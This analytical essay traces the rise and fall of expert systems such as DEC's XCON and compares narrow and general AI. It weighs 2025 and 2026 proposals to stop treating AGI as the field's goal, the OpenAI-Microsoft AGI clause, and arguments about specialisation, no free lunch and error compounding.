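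DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. DEC had a reason to advertise the savings, since it also sold computers to AI laboratories. Still, they are plausible, because a missing cable could delay an installation for weeks.

Keeping the rules current took a lot of work. Soloway and colleagues report that about half of them changed every year and that the program was becoming harder to change. With 6,200 rules, that is roughly 60 changes a week. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Most of DEC's first maintenance team were engineers with no background in AI, and nobody on the team knew the programming language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. DEC later trained maintainers with a fourteen-week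 course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

By 1989 DEC had assigned 59 technical staff to maintain its internal expert systems. Even at $150,000 each per year, which is probably too high for the time, they would have cost under $9 million a year. On DEC's own figures, XCON very likely paid for itself, although it also cost many millions to develop.

XCON paid for itself even though DEC kept changing its products, because DEC processed enough expensive orders to cover the upkeep. This counts against a common conclusion from the period, that narrow systems pay only in stable domains. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes a later system for AT&T telephone equipment, some of which changed almost as fast. Its builders kept nearly all the product knowledge in one module, which the software checked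 for contradictions. Specifications for one product had taken seven to fourteen days to reach the factory, and the new system could send them at the push of a button. The builders were reporting on their own work, but the example suggests that good design can make change affordable, though stability matters more to a firm with fewer orders and no AI department.

### The collapse of the market

Most customers were firms of that kind. Senator cites estimates that companies were investing about $1 billion a year in expert systems by 1985. Governments also put in money, partly because they feared Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national programme to build intelligent computers. DARPA, which began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, promised Congress that the initiative would produce military applications, including self-driving vehicles.

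Many start-ups sold shells like Emycin, for which buyers supplied their own rules. Buyers found that collecting the rules was the expensive part. They also had to hire specialists to maintain systems that were meant to save on experts, and because these specialists were scarce, their wages rose. Many systems also automated only a small part of someone's work. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, which takes up so little of a doctor's day that automating it hardly helps.

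According to Wikipedia's chronology, the market for Lisp machines, computers built to run the main AI programming language, collapsed in 1987 as cheaper general-purpose workstations overtook them. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of that year, and the Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI in 1988. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999.

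Rule-based programming outlived the expert systems industry. Programmers kept writing rules for business software and network security under other names, and database companies built rule processing into their products. Relational databases came out of company and university laboratories at about the same time as expert systems, and made some of their sellers very rich. They did one kind of job, storing and retrieving records, but almost every large organisation needed it. Unlike an expert system for diagnosing blood infections, a database also doesn't need a medical specialist to maintain it.

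### A success by the wrong standard?

In 1995, Hayes and Ford called expert systems "hugely successful as a technology" and blamed the Turing test for the widespread impression that the systems had failed. Critics complained that expert systems were brittle, which Hayes and Ford took to mean only that the systems didn't work outside their intended domain. People don't consider the same limit a flaw in a dishwasher. Hayes and Ford also pointed to cameras, copiers and battery chargers that used AI techniques, though no one called these devices intelligent. They thought the field was refusing to recognize its best work as AI because none of it resembled a person.

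XCON supports them, since it was useful for years and could do nothing but configure computers. But "brittle" also has a more damaging meaning. Senator uses it for systems that gave unreliable results at the edge of their own subject as well as outside it. The program in the example configures computers, so a disk drive with a built-in controller is well within its subject, and getting it wrong is a defect by any standard, human or otherwise.

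Their explanation also fits academic opinion better than it fits the market. Companies that let their expert systems lapse usually did so because of the wages of the people who maintained them, not because the systems weren't humanlike enough.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, a veteran AI researcher at Stanford, thought the field had lost sight of its original goal, which was to give programs the general problem-solving ability of humans. *Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) describes how the field shifted to "performance programs", each highly competent in one area. Nilsson believed that a return to the general goal was beginning, and that the new general programs would use specialised ones as tools, as people do. As he predicted, today's language models use specialised tools such as calculators and search engines.

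In "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" (2005), Nilsson proposed holding the field to this aim by replacing the Turing test with an employment test, which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. He reasoned that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things people do, including paid work. In later lecture slides, he listed sample jobs including financial examiner, computer programmer, receptionist and housekeeping cleaner. In *What is AGI?* (2013), MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, ranks the test as harder than Goertzel's proposal that a robot should enrol at a university and earn a degree.

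Unlike the Turing test, the employment test measures partial progress and doesn't reward a machine for hiding its strengths. It also counts whole jobs, so a program that does only the diagnostic part of a doctor's job earns little credit. OpenAI's later definition of AGI, which refers to "economically valuable work", is similar.

However, a collection of narrow systems, one for each job, could also pass the test. Nilsson knew this but argued that researchers should start with one system that had a limited but extensive set of built-in abilities, and then teach it jobs, much as employers train people. XCON's costs give his argument some support. XCON took over only part of the technical editors' work, yet DEC needed dozens of people to keep it and its sister systems up to date. Repeating that for thousands of jobs would be far too expensive. But much of the expense came from writing rules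 by hand, which a narrow system that learns from examples might avoid.

### Did the turn to narrow AI hold back learning?

Frank Rosenblatt had already built the Perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to recognise images, in the late 1950s. But during the expert-systems boom, the major AI textbooks taught symbols and rules instead. One from 1983 dismissed networks in two sentences, on the grounds that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had met with any success. Networks now dominate AI, and Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that methods that exploit growing computing power tend to beat hand-coded knowledge. One could conclude from this history that the turn to narrow AI delayed the field by twenty years.

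The dates don't fit this very well. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their influential book on the limits of single-layer networks in 1969, four years before the Lighthill report. Minsky, Simon and the other leaders who favoured symbols over networks were also the ones with grand general aims. Cyc, the most ambitious general project of the 1980s, relied on hand-coding too. Douglas Lenat planned to write down everyday knowledge until the program knew enough to learn the rest by reading, which he estimated would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules without fulfilling his vision, so a broader goal would not have made hand-coding succeed.

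Learning methods also lacked data and computing power. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* describes a speech recogniser that IBM had working by 1984. It learned from statistics instead of using grammar rules, but a mainframe took all night to process one sentence. The cheap computers that displaced expert systems later gave neural networks the computing power they needed, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* points out.

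The difficulty of collecting rules by hand encouraged researchers to look for ways to learn them from data. Much of the progress in learning then came from narrow tasks, such as IBM's effort to transcribe speech. Bell Labs trained networks to read handwritten digits, at first with data from the US Postal Service, which wanted to sort mail by ZIP code. By 1996 the networks were reading cheques in commercial machines.

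The expert systems boom probably prolonged the neglect of neural networks, because it drew money and students to rule-writing when networks were starting to improve. An important paper on training networks with several layers appeared in 1986, at the height of the boom. But the main cause of the neglect was the field's commitment to hand-written knowledge, which the builders of XCON and Cyc shared.

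## The 2025 proposal to stop treating AGI as the field's goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers should give up AGI as their goal. As a warning about how researchers choose their goals, they cite the 1980s, when the AI industry invested heavily in expert systems while few people worked on neural networks.

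The sixteen authors work at universities, research institutes and companies, including Google and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They published a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It argues a case and reports no new experiments. They don't define AGI, since their complaint is that nobody agrees on what it means. They also don't claim that narrow systems could do everything people expect of AGI.

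Their argument is based on six "traps", or obstacles to choosing worthwhile goals. They claim that talk of AGI makes each trap worse, which is more modest than claiming that it created them. But they still have to show that the field would choose better goals without the term.

### The six traps

People fall into the "Illusion of Consensus" when they use the same word and assume they want the same thing. The authors think this happens in most mentions of AGI, from news stories to company marketing. They quote the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, who writes that researchers hope to build AGI but "nobody really knows exactly what an AGI would look like". An example appears in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025), an interview with three of the authors. In January 2025, Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, told Donald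 Trump at the White House to expect AGI within his term. Margaret Mitchell, one of the authors, wonders what people think Son was talking about.

Researchers also disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, and the authors consider that healthy because it lets the concepts adapt to new technology. They object only when a shared word hides the disagreement. They credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding this problem, so researchers can avoid it without giving up AGI as a goal.

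"Supercharging Bad Science" covers several bad habits. One is to describe what a model does with a word for a human faculty and then treat that word as a finding. For example, Fei and colleagues claimed in 2022 that a model showed evidence of imagination because it could link particular objects with a more general visual context. Another habit is to confuse engineering with science. Eryk Salvaggio, another of the authors, recalls the anthropologist Diana Forsythe's finding that builders of expert systems mainly asked, "Does it work?" A scientist would also ask whether it works for the reasons they expected.

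The authors also complain that researchers present exploratory work as a test of a prediction. For example, a team might try a new model on forty tasks, find that it does unusually well on three, and then write a paper as though they had predicted those three results. A vague goal makes this easier, since almost any three results can be described as a step towards AGI.

"Presuming Value-Neutrality" means treating a decision about what matters as a technical one. The paper's example is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, in which simpler environments count for more. The measure gives a guessing game with two coins far more weight than a hospital ward, though a hospital would want the reverse. It looks neutral because nobody picks the environments by hand. The criticism is fair to anyone who would use the measure to set research priorities, but less fair to Legg and Hutter, who were looking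 for a theoretical definition. The same problem arises in research on human intelligence, where Warne and Burningham argued in 2019 for a purely statistical definition because cultural definitions vary.

The name "Goal Lottery" echoes Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery", the idea that neural networks revived in the 2010s largely because chips that suited them had become widely available. A goal wins the lottery when luck or incentives lead people to adopt it without good reasons. The authors' examples include OpenAI's definition of AGI, based on "economically valuable work", and the pursuit of top scores on popular benchmarks, which brings researchers money and reputation even though the scores are a poor guide to performance in real use. They are wary even of ARC, a set of puzzles François Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Its supporters hope it will encourage new approaches,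 but the authors expect the publicity to produce more score-chasing.

The paper's historical example is the neglect of neural networks during the expert systems boom. This supports its point about luck and fashion, but it is awkward for its case against AGI, because the fashionable goal at the time was narrow.

"Generality Debt" is named after technical debt, the extra work programmers create for later by taking shortcuts. A developer who calls a model general can put off deciding what it is for, who will use it and how to test it. The authors cite Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two prominent critics of AGI, on how this makes safety testing harder. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, for example by loading a lift with the greatest weight it is meant to carry. Nobody can say what those conditions are for a "universal algorithm for learning and acting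 in any environment".

The paper also identifies eight meanings of generality in AI research, including the number of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it accepts and its performance on cases unlike its training data. A model that handles text, pictures and sound may still fail on unfamiliar questions, so a buyer learns very little from a claim that it is general.

"Normalized Exclusion" is about who gets to choose the goals. The authors cite image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas, and say it was still doing so more than eight years after the fault was discovered. They also complain that journalists don't ask the experts in a field before repeating claims that AI will replace them, and that computing costs so much that only a few rich companies can run the largest projects. Salvaggio adds a political objection to the idea of asking an AGI how to solve climate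 change. He thinks arguing over such questions is the whole point of democracy, much as the point of a term paper is the thinking that goes into it.

Generality Debt is the trap most closely connected with AGI, because AGI is supposed to be general. Exclusion is also somewhat connected, since a system intended for everyone affects people who had no say in it, and the pursuit of AGI has concentrated on very large, expensive models. But the photo-labelling software had a narrow task and still failed the people its designers had overlooked. Researchers pursuing a fashionable narrow goal could fall into the other four traps just as easily. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, the paper's first author, grants much of this in the interview with Hendrix, saying that every problem in the section on bad science exists independently of AGI. He thinks the vagueness of the term makes them much worse. That is plausible,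 but the paper doesn't test it. One test would be to match papers that mention AGI with similar ones that don't, and compare how often the researchers specified in advance what result would have proved them wrong.

### A contract that defined AGI by profit

The clearest case of incentives shaping the meaning of AGI is the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. In 2019 Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". Under one clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a way to decide when that had happened. Willison (2026) follows the clause through its versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

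In December 2024, the news site The Information reported on a 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. That maximum was about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. By that account, a narrow product would not have counted as AGI, however profitable it was.

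The profit condition could still have had odd results. Suppose OpenAI built a system that could do any office job, and a rival then gave away an equally good one. OpenAI could no longer hope to earn $100 billion from its system, so the system would not count as AGI. If the rival went bankrupt, the same system might qualify. The clause makes sense as a repayment term because it protects investors until they can collect their return, but it would be an absurd way to describe a research goal.

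Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss the agreement under Normalized Exclusion, where they doubt that an emphasis on profit will lead to the most useful products, especially for minority groups. The agreement fits the Goal Lottery better, since the $100 billion came from OpenAI's arrangements with its investors and is unrelated to what a machine can do. They also write, without offering evidence, that the economic definition helps guide OpenAI's engineering decisions. It may, but a confidential clause about who gets paid may have meant very little to the engineers.

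Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly feared that it would declare AGI too early. The fear was reasonable because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft stood to lose. OpenAI (2025) then announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. Less would also depend on the verdict, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. But if the panel confirmed AGI, revenue sharing and Microsoft's exclusive rights would still end, and Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods before 2030. The announcement did not say what definition the panel would use. A joint statement published by Microsoft in February 2026 said the contractual definition had not changed but did not give it either.

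Two months later the companies revised the deal again. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, and both Willison and The Decoder concluded that the clause was no longer in force. Under these terms, OpenAI's suggestion in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra might be AGI did not change what it owed Microsoft.

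Few organisations had more reason than these two to define AGI, yet they eventually wrote an agreement that doesn't need the term. This lends some, though not strong, support to the complaint that AGI is too unclear for practical decisions. OpenAI also wanted the freedom to sell through other cloud providers, so the companies might have dropped even a clear clause as part of the same bargain.

### Many goals in place of one

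Blili-Hamelin and colleagues first recommend that researchers state their scientific, engineering and social goals much more precisely. Mitchell, who used to work on assistive technology, points out that its goal is to assist people. For instance, a team might aim to build a device that lets people who have lost their speech make a phone call without someone else in the room. Anyone could then check whether the device worked and whether its users wanted it.

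They also recommend pursuing many goals in many ways, which would mean sharing computing power more evenly instead of devoting most of it to AGI. They cite research that found that pluralism helps groups solve problems. But if a method works only on a large scale, ten laboratories with a tenth of the computers each may be unable to build what one laboratory with all of them could. The argument for pluralism is therefore strongest when researchers don't yet know which method will work, and weaker once they have good evidence for one that needs a lot of computing power.

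Finally, they want more people to help choose the goals, including users, experts from other fields, the people AI affects and the workers who label its training data. They think this would be fairer and would also bring in better ideas.

Blili-Hamelin and his coauthors consider the obvious reply, that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. They think well of some attempts, including the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues, and admit they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps. Blili-Hamelin tells Hendrix he was surprised by how many thoughtful accounts of AGI he found. Even so, the paper gives three reasons for dropping the goal.

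The authors argue that AGI conflicts with their recommendations, since much of its appeal is that it gives the field a single vision. This won't persuade anyone who hasn't already accepted the recommendations. The authors also concede that a shared goal may be crucial in some situations, such as the response to climate change. And a laboratory can have one distant goal and many precise ones along the way.

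Their argument about hype is better. They say "intelligence" and "generality" sound like promises to help with almost any need, so companies and politicians can use AGI to justify demands for money and power however carefully researchers define it. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI in far more detail than most, but someone who sees only GPT-5's total score of 57% may well conclude that engineers are more than halfway to a machine that can do anything, and better scoring wouldn't prevent this. But dropping the term might not help much either. Son told Trump that the goal after AGI would be artificial superintelligence, so a replacement term is already in use.

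The authors' remaining reason is that technology should serve people, and that researchers who pursue AGI tend to forget this. If the field insists on one overarching goal, the authors suggest "the support and benefit of human beings".

The goal of benefiting human beings is at least as vague as AGI. A hearing aid and a new antibiotic both benefit human beings, but the goal doesn't help decide which to fund first, or what to do when a product helps its users and puts other people out of work. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", so the authors and their opponents can both endorse the goal while wanting very different things. This is the same Illusion of Consensus that AGI creates.

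The paper gives a partial answer. Researchers already have well-tested ways to find out whether a technology meets the needs of its users or patients, and the paper expresses hope that democratic debate could settle disagreements about the common good. Benefit is also openly a question of values, so people are unlikely to mistake it for a technical measurement. Benefit is therefore a reasonable test of a particular product, but it is much less useful for choosing between research programmes whose products don't exist yet.

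### Do researchers treat AGI as their goal?

The paper assumes that the field treats AGI as its north star. A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, gives some reason to doubt this. AAAI (2025) asked a panel of 24 experienced researchers to report on the future of AI research, and opened a survey on the same topics to its whole community. Of the 475 people who responded, about a fifth were students, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% gave a corporate research laboratory, and just over half were in North America.

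In a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, van der Weij reported that 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over "the direct pursuit of AGI", which 23% preferred. Some very large companies have declared AGI their goal, but if the respondents are typical, most academic researchers don't share it.

The choice is odd, though, because a researcher could want both options. Hardly any engineer would want a system with an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit, and someone who hopes to build AGI may well want it to have an acceptable one. Choosing the option of an acceptable balance therefore doesn't amount to rejecting AGI, and it doesn't show what a researcher thinks of narrow systems. It would have been more informative to ask researchers how they would divide a fixed budget between general and specialised work.

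The 77% may also come from well under 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31%, or about 147 people, answered those on AI with a physical body. People who chose to answer the AGI questions may have stronger opinions about AGI than their colleagues.

Some other results suggest that most researchers don't see general and specialised work as rivals. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 47% called research on human-level reasoning essential and another 42% called it valuable. For reasoning in particular domains, the figures were 43% and 50%. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, and that 76% thought it unlikely that scaling up existing methods would lead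 to AGI. Respondents made that forecast before seeing any of the models released since spring 2025, and it was about methods, not about whether AGI is a good goal.

The survey supports the Goal Lottery more directly. Mezha, a Ukrainian news site, reports that 74% of respondents agreed that hype drives AI research. This refers to hype in general, so respondents may have had more than AGI in mind.

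### The case for a vague goal

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI says AGI could increase abundance, speed up the global economy and help people discover "new scientific knowledge that changes the limits of possibility". It imagines a world where "all of us have access to help with almost any cognitive task". The company also warns of misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption, but considers the possible benefits very great.

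The phrase "almost any" suggests a reply to the demand for specific goals. A committee listing worthwhile uses for AI would include cancer and clean energy, but it would probably leave out writing a letter to a landlord or fixing a spreadsheet formula. A general system can meet many needs that are too small or unusual to make such a list, without a separate research project for each one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want more communities to have a say in what AI does. A model that responds to whatever people type gives them some say, but only after the company has decided how to build it.

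The goal also influenced at least one important decision. When OpenAI needed money for computing in 2019, it said the obvious solution was to build a product, but that this "would mean changing our focus". It licensed its early technology to Microsoft instead, and Fortune puts Microsoft's investment since then at more than $13 billion. AGI was a vague goal, but it gave OpenAI a reason to keep working on general systems instead of settling for one product, and it gave Microsoft something to invest in. OpenAI later built a product, ChatGPT, on the general models from this work.

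But from day to day, the people building those models worked toward a precise goal rather than AGI. They trained the models to predict the next word of a text. Engineers could measure their progress against that goal, while the vaguer goal of AGI attracted the money. Critics of the AGI goal can fairly say that a more modest aim, such as a program that handles many kinds of writing, might have led to the same research. Defenders can answer that nobody would have spent $13 billion on that. We can't settle the matter from history, because no comparable company with a modest goal and the same budget exists. Still, the field made rapid technical progress with a muddled goal, which one would not expect from the paper's account of the traps.

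The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes a middle position in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* He believes that AGI could change the world but that large language models are the wrong way to get there. In a New York Times essay, he urged technology companies to "concentrate on narrow, specialized A.I. tools engineered for particular problems", and cited Waymo's self-driving cars and Google DeepMind's work as good examples. On the same day, he signed the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues. He thinks its weights are fairly arbitrary and developers can game its tests, but he signed because he wants a clearer account of what a flexible, general mind would be.

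Marcus therefore supports the better definition that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider insufficient, but agrees with them that the industry should aim at something else for now. These positions are consistent, because a goal can be worth defining before it is worth pursuing. His evidence for narrow tools is weaker. He cites a study by MIT's NANDA Initiative in which 95% of companies that piloted AI found little or no return. The figure comes from 2025, so it doesn't cover 2026 models, and it doesn't compare general tools with specialised ones. Some of those companies might have been just as disappointed with a specialised tool, as many buyers of expert systems were.

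## The 2026 proposal to replace AGI with fast specialisation

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues wanted AI researchers to stop organising the field around a single goal. Judah Goldfeder and Philippe Wyder, writing with Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Yann LeCun, want to keep a single goal but replace AGI with a better one. Their position paper came out in February 2026. LeCun is a neural network pioneer and Turing Award winner who was for years Meta's best-known AI researcher.

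The 2026 proposal would replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that are beyond them. It measures SAI by how quickly a system learns. Suppose a hospital gives such a system a large collection of old X-rays. The system may know nothing about X-rays at first, and a lack of unrelated skills, such as writing poetry, wouldn't count against it. It would be judged on how soon it reads X-rays better than the radiologists do.

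Goldfeder and colleagues think a definition of AGI should be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and find that every well-known definition fails at least one of these conditions. They call Legg and Hutter's definition unfeasible because no finite machine could do well in every environment a computer can simulate. They call Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent because it is meant to define general intelligence but covers only human abilities. They say OpenAI's definition is impossible to assess because testers would have to add new jobs forever.

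The charge of inconsistency is the weakest because it depends on reading "general" as "unlimited". Few people use the word that way; a general hospital, for example, provides only medical care. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply and answer that wording matters when it defines the goal of an entire field, because people who think humans are general will aim too low and try to copy humans. The warning is fair, but researchers can heed it and still use the word.

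The paper's table of failures lists OpenAI's definition of AGI twice. One entry credits it to Morris and colleagues, who had only reviewed it, and labels it inconsistent. The other credits it to OpenAI and labels it impossible to assess. The two verdicts don't contradict each other, since a note explains that the table gives one fault per definition even where there are several. But the duplication and misattribution are awkward in a paper that accuses others of carelessness about definitions.

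### Magnus Carlsen and the meaning of "general"

The proposal starts from the claim that human intelligence is specialised. Evolution prepared people to survive in the physical world, so they find walking easy and chess hard. For computers the reverse is usually true, a pattern called Moravec's paradox. Goldfeder and colleagues think people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive the problems they can't handle.

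Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player of all time. They conclude that he is good at chess only in comparison with other people, since programmers can now easily write a far stronger player.

LeCun had already made this argument on a podcast in December 2025, where he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". He said people are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

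Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as doing well across all computable environments. Hassabis used "general intelligence" to mean the capacity to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compared the brain to a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. As for Carlsen, Hassabis found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

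Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain were roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, a real person has limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both sides' arguments apply too broadly. An old laptop is also roughly a Turing machine, so Hassabis's sense of "general" doesn't distinguish a brain from a laptop. But if handling only a tiny fraction of all possible problems makes something specialised, then everything finite is specialised, including any SAI that engineers could build. The Carlsen example also concerns how well people do a task, whereas generality concerns how many tasks they can do. The program that beats Carlsen is better than he is at chess, but it can't do other things people can, such as book a flight.

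The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can quickly learn a very wide range of things. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January both Hassabis and LeCun said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. Later in the year they sounded further apart. According to The Decoder, Hassabis saw humanity in the foothills of the singularity, while LeCun suggested that current models aren't intelligent, because intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training.

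### No free lunch

The mathematical case for specialisation relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues take from a 1997 paper by Wolpert and Macready. Applied to learning, the theorem means that all learners do equally well on average across all possible tasks.

In a simple example, there are four kinds of berry: small red, large red, small blue and large blue. Each kind is either safe or poisonous, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible worlds. A learner finds out whether the first three kinds are safe and has to guess about the large blue ones. Two of the 16 worlds always fit what it has found out, one in which large blue berries are safe and one in which they are poisonous, so any guess is right in one and wrong in the other. Every learner therefore guesses correctly in 8 of the 16 worlds, or 50%.

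Now suppose that colour alone determines whether a berry is poisonous. Only four of the 16 worlds remain, and how the learner guesses matters a great deal.

| How the learner guesses about large blue berries | Correct in all 16 worlds | Correct in the 4 worlds where colour decides |
|---|---|---|
| Same as small blue berries | 8 | 4 |
| Opposite of small blue berries | 8 | 0 |
| Always poisonous | 8 | 2 |

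Real tasks are much more like the four worlds than the 16. If berries differed in 20 yes-or-no features, there would be about a million kinds and 2 to the power of a million possible worlds. In almost all of these worlds, poison would be distributed among the kinds as if by coin tosses. Nobody could learn to predict which berries are poisonous in such a world, and we don't need a machine that can. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, similarly answers people who use the theorem to dismiss AGI by pointing out that it holds only over the whole set of theoretically possible sequences.

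The theorem shows that a learner has to assume something about its tasks, as Goldfeder and colleagues say, but not that the assumptions have to be narrow. For example, the assumption that similar things tend to behave alike helps with berries, X-rays and insurance claims. The theorem also doesn't by itself invalidate Legg and Hutter's definition, because it gives every possible world equal weight, while their measure gives simple environments much more weight than complicated ones.

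Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a machine dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This assumes that each task needs its own share, but a student who learns arithmetic for accountancy doesn't have to learn it again for carpentry.

### When tasks interfere with each other

Sometimes, though, learning one task makes a network worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. Suppose engineers train one network to judge whether reviews of thrillers and cars are favourable. "Unpredictable" is praise for a thriller but a complaint about a car's brakes. Say the network stores a single number for the word, ideally +1 for thrillers and −1 for cars. Each thriller review pushes the number up and each car review pushes it down. With equal numbers of reviews, it settles near 0, so the word barely affects the network's judgement.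 Two separate networks would each learn the right number for their own kind of review.

For a word like "excellent", the ideal number is +1 for both tasks, so the shared network learns that number from twice as many examples. Combining tasks can therefore help or hurt, depending on how much they have in common.

A network can also avoid the conflict by tracking which kind of review it is processing. A mixture-of-experts model does something like this, using a router to pick a few of its many smaller networks, or "experts", for each piece of input. Goldfeder and colleagues see these models as an admission that general systems work best by specialising internally. Engineers also have another motive, since running only a few experts at a time makes a very large model cheaper to use. The result is still one model that people can ask about both thrillers and brakes, so a laboratory can have the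 benefits of specialisation without giving up general-purpose models.

Goldfeder and colleagues allow for this. They doubt that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry would match a protein specialist such as AlphaFold "unless it internally recovers specialization". This exception makes it hard to think of a result that would count against them. If the general system does worse, they predicted it, and if it does as well, they can say it specialised internally.

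The proposal also draws on biology and business. A generalist animal has traits suited to several environments but never the best combination for any one of them, and a firm that performs too poorly in its market disappears. In a March 2026 blog post, Natnael Getahun objects that an animal can't easily change its environment or its body, while engineers can change an AI system's design, cost and computing power. Getahun would rather reduce negative transfer than give up on general AI, arguing that one improved general system would meet people's needs much sooner than a long series of specialised ones. Computing power always costs money, so some trade-off between generality and performance will remain, but it can shrink, and a specialist's lead today may not last.

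### Reconciling specialisation with the bitter lesson

Goldfeder and colleagues defend specialisation while agreeing with Sutton's bitter lesson of 2019, which seems to count against it. The lesson is that methods that exploit computing power tend to beat hand-coded knowledge. They distinguish what engineers know about a domain from whether a system concentrates on it. As computing power grows, they say, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a good protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

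XCON and IBM's speech recogniser both had narrow tasks, but XCON relied on hand-written rules while the recogniser learned from data. The bitter lesson counts against XCON's rules, not against its narrow task.

AlphaFold, their best example, fits the bitter lesson less well. They credit its success to "task-specific training and architectural choices", and designing a network around proteins takes knowledge of proteins, the kind of knowledge Sutton expects to matter less. Concentrating on one domain also limits the training data available. That hardly matters for reading postcodes, where examples are plentiful. In a subject with few examples, a method that also learns from other subjects may make better use of a large computer, and the bitter lesson would then favour generality.

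### Do small errors ruin long tasks?

Goldfeder and colleagues also have an argument against large language models in particular. These models write one piece of text at a time and use each piece as input for the next, so an early mistake can spoil what follows. The paper claims that their errors "diverge exponentially with prediction length" and cites a 2024 lecture by LeCun. If each step has a probability e of going wrong, the probability of getting through n steps without an error is

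P = (1 − e)^n

With a 1% chance of error at each step, the model's chance of making no errors falls just below 50% after 69 steps. It is about 37% after 100 steps and about one in 23,000 after 1,000.

The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent and that no error can be repaired. An AI coding assistant often violates the last assumption by running its program, reading the error message and fixing the faulty line. Even when all three assumptions hold, a model with a lower error rate can complete longer tasks. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is back to about 37%.

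METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has measured how long a task models can handle. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. This is the time a person needs for the task, and the model is usually several times faster. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

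The growth in task length from 4 minutes to 12 hours counts against the prediction that accumulating errors would keep language models from doing long tasks. It doesn't refute the formula, because a 180-fold fall in the error rate would produce the same growth. A better test of the formula is how one model's failures are distributed.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. METR normally runs each task six times. If the failures were independent slips and each run had an even chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed in all six runs on only about one task in 64. Most of its failures therefore came from particular things it couldn't do.

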